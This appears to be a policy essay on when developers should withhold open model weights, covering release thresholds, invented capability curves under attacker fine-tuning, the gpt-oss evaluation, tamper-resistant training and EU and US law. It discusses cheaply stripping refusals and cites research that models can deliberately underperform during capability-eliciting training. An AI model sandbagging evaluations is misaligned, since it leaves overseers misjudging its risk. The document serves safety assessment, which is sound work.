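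The first bracket is the effect of removing refusals, and the second is the effect of further training. The curve of S(B) against the budget starts at the helpful-only score.

The evaluators would need to test the model on tasks it hadn't trained on, since otherwise the curve might only reflect memorized answers. They should also state how often the helpful-only version succeeds per attempt before training, and whether its successes are spread over many tasks or confined to a few. They should report the budget in both episodes and money, because the price of an episode varies so much.

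The table below shows three invented models that all score zero before modification. The last row gives the estimated number of groups of 16 attempts with at least one success in the first 10,000 episodes, if the success rate stayed at its starting value.

| | Steep curve | Flat curve | Late-rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Helpful-only version, no further training | 8% | 2% | 0.1% |
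| After 1,000 episodes | 41% | 2% | 0.1% |
| After 10,000 episodes | 46% | 3% | 0.1% |
| After 100,000 episodes | 47% | 3% | 38% |
| Expected successful groups in 10,000 episodes | 460 | 173 | 10 |

The claim about small amounts of training predicts this steep curve. The model probably had most of the ability already, and the curve levels off at about 47%, which is a much better estimate of the danger than the original zero. The evaluators should still check what changed, because a model can also improve very quickly by only learning to write its commands in the right format. An attacker would benefit either way, but if format was the problem, better instructions might have produced the same improvement without training.

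The flat curve is reassuring because the model had successes to learn from. It started with a 2% success rate, and 10,000 episodes should have produced about 173 successful groups, more than twice the 80 or so that were enough in nine out of ten runs in the puzzle world. If that much reinforcement doesn't help, the model probably lacks the skill, or the training method is bad. Running the same method on another model known to have the skill would help rule out a bad method.

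A flat curve is much weaker evidence that a model can't learn a task when its starting success rate is tiny. At a rate of 0.1%, a run of 1,000 episodes should produce about one successful group, so the curve would almost certainly stay flat even if the model could learn the task from more successes. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 failures that limit is 0.3%, which doesn't rule out the late-rising model. At a budget where half of all runs fail by chance, a tester who does only one run may also draw the wrong conclusion.

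A flat curve is valuable evidence when it rests on enough successes. *Exploration Hacking* (April 2026), by Jang, Falck and colleagues, argues that a developer can make a stronger case for a model's safety if even reinforcement learning fails to bring out a dangerous ability. It also reports that models built for the purpose could deliberately underperform during such training, although current leading models showed no spontaneous tendency to do so. Failure to bring out an ability therefore does not prove that it is absent.

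The late-rising curve looks the same as a flat one until some point past 10,000 episodes. The model may already have had the ability but used it so rarely that training needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce enough successes. Or it may have learned new skills one at a time, each making the next possible to learn. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators could give the original helpful-only version several thousand attempts at the tasks the trained version eventually solved. If the tasks are long, though, failing every attempt would be only weak evidence that the original lacked the ability.

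In judging how dangerous the weights are, the explanation matters less than whether an attacker could afford the training. By AISI's estimates, an attempt at The Last Ones that uses the full 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, 100,000 attempts would cost $4.6 million with GLM-5.2 and $119,000 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, so an evaluation for such an attacker could not safely stop at 10,000 episodes.

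## What follows for decisions to publish model weights

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can set a release threshold, which is the test result that would make it keep the weights private. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for setting these thresholds, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

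### Four thresholds

A threshold needs a limit, such as a 20% success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and a version of the model to apply it to. Let S be the success rate, T the highest rate the developer will accept, and B the amount of training an attacker could afford. There are four main rules for when to publish:

- **Unmodified model:** S(unmodified) < T
- **Helpful-only model:** S(helpful-only) < T
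- **Trained model:** S(B) < T
- **Added risk:** S(B) − S_public(B) < d

In the last rule, S_public is the success rate that the best already published model reaches after the same training, and d is the largest increase the developer will accept. The table applies the rules to the three invented models from the previous section, with T at 20% and d at 10 percentage points. In this example, the best public model reaches 40% after 100,000 training episodes.

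| Rule | Steep curve | Flat curve | Late-rising curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0%, publish | 0%, publish | 0%, publish |
| Helpful-only model | 8%, publish | 2%, publish | 0.1%, publish |
| Trained model, 1,000 episodes | 41%, withhold | 2%, publish | 0.1%, publish |
| Trained model, 100,000 episodes | 47%, withhold | 3%, publish | 38%, withhold |
| Added risk, 100,000 episodes | +7 points, publish | −37 points, publish | −2 points, publish |

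A threshold applied to the unmodified model identifies models that will do harm for anyone who asks, which matters because most people use a model without modifying it. But it misses any dangerous behavior that refusals and early stopping hide, and a developer can pass it by adding refusals that an attacker may be able to remove for $20. Wallace and colleagues name Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as releases whose developers relied on refusal rates.

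Applying the limit to a helpful-only model accounts for abilities that refusals would hide, but not for those the model would gain through reinforcement learning. Anthropic tests its closed models this way, and AISI's tests of open-weight models come close because those models seldom refused. Developers should do at least this before publishing a model's weights.

A threshold on the trained model also catches abilities that take practice to bring out. It is expensive to apply, though, and doesn't account for attackers who have more money or better methods than the testers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of testing is necessary for judging what people could do with a model after modifying it. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss.

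Under the added-risk rule, a developer considers how much risk one more release would add. This avoids holding a model back for dangers that the public already faces, and Zhang calls the idea central to many risk analyses. But two developers can use different baselines, or imagine different attackers, and get results that look comparable but aren't. The rule also misses danger that builds up over many releases. Moonshot's stated aim of not extending the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability is a loose and very permissive version of this rule. If the frontier includes closed models, Moonshot could publish weights as dangerous as the best closed model and still meet that aim.

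### Whose budget?

The trained-model threshold depends on B, which developers rarely specify. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026 and found that some described attackers in terms as vague as "well-resourced" and "low-skilled". Magic gave one of the more precise descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely published nothing of the kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

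Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers are based partly on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars. Zhang places malicious fine-tuning at the scale of OpenAI's study in the $1 million to $10 million tier.

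The table shows how many attempts at The Last Ones each tier would pay for at AISI's prices of $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It leaves out the cost of adjusting the weights and building enough practice networks.

| Tier | Upper limit | Attempts with GLM-5.2 | Attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $1,000 | 22 | 840 |
| Low | $50,000 | 1,100 | 42,000 |
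| Moderate | $1 million | 22,000 | 840,000 |
| High | $10 million | 217,000 | 8.4 million |
| Substantial | None | No limit | No limit |

Suppose the invented models cost as much to run as GLM-5.2. A developer worried about an attacker with $1,000 would publish all three, because that buys only 22 attempts, too few to teach them much. An attacker with $50,000 could take the model with the steep curve to 41%, so the developer should withhold it. The late-rising model would clearly fail only against an attacker with several million dollars, or $119,000 at DeepSeek's price. So the same test results can justify publishing or withholding a model, depending on the attacker's assumed budget, which many policies don't state.

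Attackers are limited by technical skill as well as money. In Zhang's scheme, only attackers in the top two of five tiers for technical skill can change a model's weights themselves. One example profile is a radicalized graduate researcher who works alone, has several months and less than $1,000, and is in the second-lowest skill tier. This person could run a model but not retrain it, so a developer who considered only this attacker might set the training budget at zero.

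A researcher can download a model that somebody else has retrained. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. When a developer tests a model before publishing its weights, the training budget should therefore reflect what the best-equipped person likely to share the result could afford. For removing refusals, that person may be a hobbyist. It is less clear that anyone who could pay for a long run on simulated networks would give the result away. A criminal group or an intelligence service would have reason to keep the retrained model private, but could still use it. A developer may need two budgets, a smaller one for modified models that will circulate freely and a larger one for attackers who train their own.

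### How OpenAI decided to publish gpt-oss

OpenAI used both the trained-model and added-risk thresholds when it decided to publish the gpt-oss weights in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss toward harm, assuming a budget in the millions of dollars, then asked whether the result was dangerous in absolute terms and whether it was more dangerous than what was already public.

To judge the trained gpt-oss's capability in absolute terms, the researchers used OpenAI's "High" level, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, and the trained gpt-oss did worse than o3 overall, so the researchers inferred that gpt-oss was below it too. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how far below the level gpt-oss was. A month earlier, OpenAI had released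 ChatGPT Agent, which it was already treating as High in biology.

To estimate the added risk, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three models whose weights were already public, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. After further training to bring out its biological capabilities, gpt-oss was about as good as Kimi K2 on unwritten laboratory know-how and slightly better than DeepSeek at finding mistakes in procedures. On long answers about creating biological threats, it was within the margin of error of all three. On a test of troubleshooting real laboratory procedures, even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than the other three. OpenAI concluded that publishing the weights might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what models could do. This contributed to its decision to release them.

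The comparison was uneven because the team trained only gpt-oss toward harm. The rival models would probably have scored higher after similar training, so the test most likely overstated the risk that gpt-oss added. Overstating that risk is a safer error for a developer than understating it. A fairer test would have required several times the resources, and the researchers say they didn't have the capacity for it.

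They also warned about relying on added risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could raise the public frontier to a high or critical level "even without any clear step change improvements". For example, if the best public model succeeds at 30% of dangerous tasks and each new release may add up to 5 points, six releases can raise that rate to 60% without any developer breaking the rule.

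Gains in hacking ability may be adding up in this way. Kimi K3 scored about 8 percentage points higher on ExploitBench than GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model a month earlier. Six more gains of that size would take open-weight models past the July average of the leading US models. Later gains may be larger or smaller, but a developer that compared each new model only with the previous one would miss the total increase.

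Measuring against a baseline from a fixed date would solve this, and so would setting an absolute limit on risk alongside the limit on added risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both absolute and added risk. But if another company has already published a model above the absolute limit, a developer that withholds a similar model protects almost nobody and gives up the benefits of publishing it. An absolute limit works much better if all the leading developers adopt it before any of them reaches it.

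### Four to seven months behind

People often argue for publishing weights by pointing to what attackers could get anyway, so the gap between open-weight and closed models matters. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks that test specific skills, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the network result because it tested the models on fewer networks than short tasks.

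A developer could argue that holding back a model achieves little, since another company will soon publish an equally good one. If a release makes a dangerous ability public m months early, the added harm is roughly m times the harm per month, which may be small if m is small.

Developers sometimes argue that withholding a model's weights makes little difference because someone else will soon publish a comparable model. For a single release, this is sometimes right. Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within about a month, so withholding GLM-5.2 might have delayed public access to its abilities only briefly. But the argument fails when applied to every release, since the delay is short partly because developers keep publishing. Together they determine when the public gets an ability, even though each can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

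AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A month's delay may be worth a lot if defenders use it to repair widely used software, but very little if they don't.

The proper baseline for judging the risk of publishing a model's weights is what an attacker can get a closed model to do. A customer who wants to misuse a closed model has to get past its safeguards and avoid being banned, so the baseline may be much lower than the model's score in a laboratory test with the safeguards off. An open-weight model could therefore add risk even if closed models are more capable.

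AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to open-weight models as published. If further training would improve them, an attacker with a retrained model may be less far behind. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, gives some reason to expect this. It attributes K3's gap to the best closed models less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long tasks, including adapting to setbacks. Part of that reliability is persistence, which better software or training might improve, though recovering from a setback also takes skill.

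The lag between open-weight and closed models could also grow again. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Even a lag of a few months can mean a model is much less capable on the hardest tasks, as K3's failure to run code of its choice in the UK AISI / CAISI tests suggests.

### Can developers make weights hard to retrain?

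Tamper-resistant training is intended to make a model's weights resist harmful training, so that a developer could publish a capable model with less risk. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen such defenses and divides them into two strategies. *Anchoring* aims to stop harmful training from making the model more harmful. *Self-destruction* lets the training proceed but aims to make the model useless in the process. Either strategy, if it worked, would keep an attacker from getting a model that is both harmful and capable.

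Many of these defenses work by rehearsing an attack. During its own training, the developer simulates a short harmful training run on the current weights θ, which gives altered weights θ′. It then adjusts the original weights to make the altered ones less useful to an attacker:

L(θ) = L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

Training minimizes the total L. L_align is low when the released model is safe and useful, and R is high when the simulated attack has succeeded. λ sets how much weight the developer gives to making the attack fail. An anchoring defense might define R by how harmful the altered model is, and a self-destruction defense by how well that model still performs ordinary tasks.

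The developer simulates an attack of a fixed length, but a real attacker can choose to train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested six defenses on four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They attacked each defended model at three settings, for 72 runs in all. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, and the researchers measured harmfulness during training.

In all 72 runs, the attack made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive attack on Llama-3.1-8B, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of an undefended one. But one defense kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only by losing general ability, which the self-destruction defenses were partly designed to cause.

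This experiment is strong evidence against treating the tested defenses as permanent protection, but it covered only supervised training of small chat models. It didn't include the defense by Feng and colleagues, which targets reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether that defense would survive a longer attack. Casper and colleagues expect no safeguard to survive enough fine-tuning on enough data, and think developers can only hope to make harmful training "sufficiently onerous".

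Whether a delay is worth having depends on the attacker's budget. If a defense made every attack ten times as expensive, removing a small model's refusals would cost $200 instead of $20, which would stop hardly anyone. Training the steep-curve model for 1,000 episodes at GLM-5.2's price would cost $460,000 instead of $46,000, which would put it out of reach of Zhang's second-lowest tier. Tamper resistance could therefore do more to prevent the training of agents than the removal of refusals, but no experiment described here tested it on agents. A developer that wants credit for such a defense should continue the attack until it has spent the whole budget in its threshold, rather than stop while the defense still looks good.

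### What the law counts

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, someone who downloads a model, retrains it and publishes the result becomes a provider only if the retraining uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it). Even then, the new provider has to document only the changes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

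The law firm Freshfields explains that the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the EU AI Act's term for dangers that could affect the whole Union. Compute is a proxy for such a change. If the person modifying the model doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

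A dangerous change can take far less than one-third of a model's original training compute. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models learned what the filter had removed after further training on only about 0.06% as much text as they had originally trained on. For a model of the same size, compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so reaching one-third would have taken about 600 times as much further training.

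Reinforcement learning of an agent can also stay well below the trigger. Take an invented model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. By a common rule of thumb, it needs about 2 operations per parameter to produce a token and 6 more to learn from it. If an attacker runs 10,000 episodes of a million tokens each, the total is

10,000 × 10⁶ × 8 × 10¹¹ = 8 × 10²¹ operations

or about one four-hundredth of the fallback trigger. In money, the trigger itself is equal to several million dollars of computing. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and $2 per hour for each chip, both rough assumptions, it comes to about $4.6 million. Nobody below Zhang's second-highest tier for money could reach it.

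The trigger measures how much training someone did, so it can't detect a small fine-tune that is dangerous because of what it changed. Removing a model's refusals takes very little compute and can change its behavior a great deal. A company could use far more compute teaching a model to write better marketing copy without making it any more dangerous.

The Commission says it chose a high trigger to spare the many developers who adapt models for ordinary purposes. A lower trigger would burden them and do little about attackers, who are unlikely to comply. But the rule means that the original developer has to assess the risk of modification before release, because nobody else will have a duty to do so.

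European law places some of that duty on developers. Free and open-source models are exempt from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes if their training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of those models must assess and reduce the risks and carry out adversarial testing. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Its FAQ doesn't specify how much further training the tests should include, though the results can depend on it. Özcan and colleagues say the voluntary Code of Practice, which helps companies comply with the Act, acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release. It encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

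The compute trigger doesn't apply to a developer's own later training. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, any further development by the original provider is part of the same model's life cycle and never creates a new model. On that reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be the same model as Kimi K3, although it scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's hacking test. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date throughout the life cycle, so this needn't be a loophole, but the legal category is a poor guide to ability.

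American rules mostly concern transparency. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern their AI work and reduce its risks. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning toward that total, so it covers modification but again measures it by the amount of computing. No federal statute covers modified weights. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reports that the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of new frontier models exempts open-weight models made by US companies. If so, the review leaves out the American models that developers will be least able to control after release.

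Stronger rules would face legal and practical obstacles. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections, whether or not American courts regard model weights as speech. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at certain points.

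### What strict thresholds would cost

In the summer of 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed an open letter supporting open-weight AI. According to Slater (2026) in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, the letter argued that such models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security, and it asked for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. Masnick (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that OpenAI and Google signed a few days after the letter came out. Anthropic, which has never published a model's weights, did not sign.

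Some of these benefits have clear examples. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety research on a model near the frontier. Much of the research on refusals and persistence described earlier also needed public weights. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to models it could run itself. The overall economic value is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of it, so they inferred it from the value of open science and open-source software.

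The security benefit is disputed. An open-weight model lets more people look for flaws, and defenders can use what they find. Zhang replies that an attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a defender has to guard against all of them and can't yet fully trust AI tools to help. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly organizations fix the flaws defenders find.

People who favor publishing can reasonably worry that a worst-case threshold would block the release of almost every model. Moonshot's models became better at hacking as they became better at programming, so any excellent programming model might fail. A tester can always imagine a richer attacker, and an attacker with enough money could build a dangerous model without the published weights. A developer also can't prove that no training method would bring out dangerous behavior. The machine learning professor David Krueger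 told Canadian legislators, in testimony that Zhang quotes, that current tests of a model "cannot show that it is safe".

A demanding threshold doesn't have to stop every release if the worst case is limited. Wallace and colleagues excluded attackers who could build a similar model themselves and so wouldn't need gpt-oss. They considered only severe harms, and they required evidence of safety against a specified attacker rather than proof. OpenAI published gpt-oss after this test. The same threshold would stop more releases today, as it should, because open-weight models have become much better at hacking since then.

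A developer can also choose an option between publishing the weights and withholding them. Casper and colleagues describe staged release, in which the developer first gives partial access, watches for unexpected uses and changes its plans if necessary. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of access, with more openness for models whose developers can show that the risks are manageable. Both approaches delay some of the benefits of release, and the developer still can't take the weights back once it publishes them.

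The hardest objection to answer is that if only American developers adopt strict thresholds, users may download a Chinese model that went through less testing. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the United States to make safer ones a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. But an American open-weight model is safer in the relevant sense only if it stays safer after someone retrains it. Although better refusals would do little to stop an attacker, leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data might do more, at least against attackers who can't obtain the omitted data themselves.
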